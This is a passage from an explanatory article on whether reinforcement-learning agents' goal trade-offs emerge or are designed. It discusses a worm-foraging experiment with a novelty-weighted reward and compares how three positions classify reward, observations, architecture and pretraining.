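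The second experiment produced a larger difference. A worm was hidden at the end of one of three corridors, and each time the agent ate it, a new worm appeared in one of the other two. The agent planned with a learned model that wrongly assumed it could see everything relevant. The researchers gave it a reward with two parts,

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second part rewards it for doing something it has not done recently.

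| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck because its model kept predicting a worm where the agent had found one before. With the best-performing reward function, the agent searched the corridors systematically.

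No designer chose the weights in the last row, which set how much food counts relative to novelty, although the researchers did choose to weigh those two things. They also gave the agent a built-in planner, which used the weights to calculate the value of every action at each step. The outer search therefore shows how the relative weights could emerge, but not how an agent could come to make comparisons.

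Singh and colleagues argue that extra rewards like these mainly make up for an agent's limitations. An agent rewarded only for food would need no extra reward for exploring if it had a long enough life, a complete view of its surroundings and a method that always finds the best policy. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since a simple reward might be enough for an ideal learner but not for a real one. The hunger penalty that helped agents discover trade in the simulated fruit market had a similar role.

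Another way to study built-in motivation is to add a theory of animal motivation to an agent. *Testing Behavioral Theories of Motivation in Atari Agents*, a 2026 project, adds several such theories from behavioural neuroscience to a model-free agent's decision process to see how each changes the agent's exploration and responses to cues. The project is in progress and has not yet published its full experimental results.

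### What counts as design

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as design. A designer can specify an agent's reward, observations, available actions, network architecture and any earlier training. None of the three sides goes through this list item by item, but their arguments suggest the following answers.

| What the designer specifies | *Reward is enough* | Vamplew and colleagues | Core knowledge |
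|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Part of the problem | Design, because a single number fixes the trade-off in advance | Not central |
| Observations | Part of the problem | Design, if they include separate costs | Design, if they already identify objects and obstacles |
| Available actions | Part of the problem | Part of the problem | Part of the problem |
| Architecture | Part of the solution, which the hypothesis leaves open | Design, if it estimates each goal separately | Design, if it includes a planner or a model of physics |
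| Earlier training | Learning, though not necessarily from reward | Not discussed | A possible substitute for building knowledge in |

People can therefore disagree about whether the same agent is an example of emergence or design. DreamerV2 learned from experience when patches would run out, but its designers had given it a world model to learn with. A language model choosing between boxes received probabilities only as observations, but with them it no longer had to solve the hardest part of the problem. The available actions can also decide the outcome, since an agent that cannot quit can never show that a task has become too costly.

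In Singh and colleagues' approach, the outer search, rather than the designer, chooses the reward. The designer still chooses the measure of fitness and the features that the reward can depend on. In the worm experiment, the search could find how much to reward novelty only because the designer had made novelty one of the two options.

Training that comes before reinforcement learning is the hardest case to classify. The developers of a language model choose the text it learns from, which includes many examples of people weighing costs against benefits. But nobody writes the comparison into the program, and the model does not have to learn it from reward.
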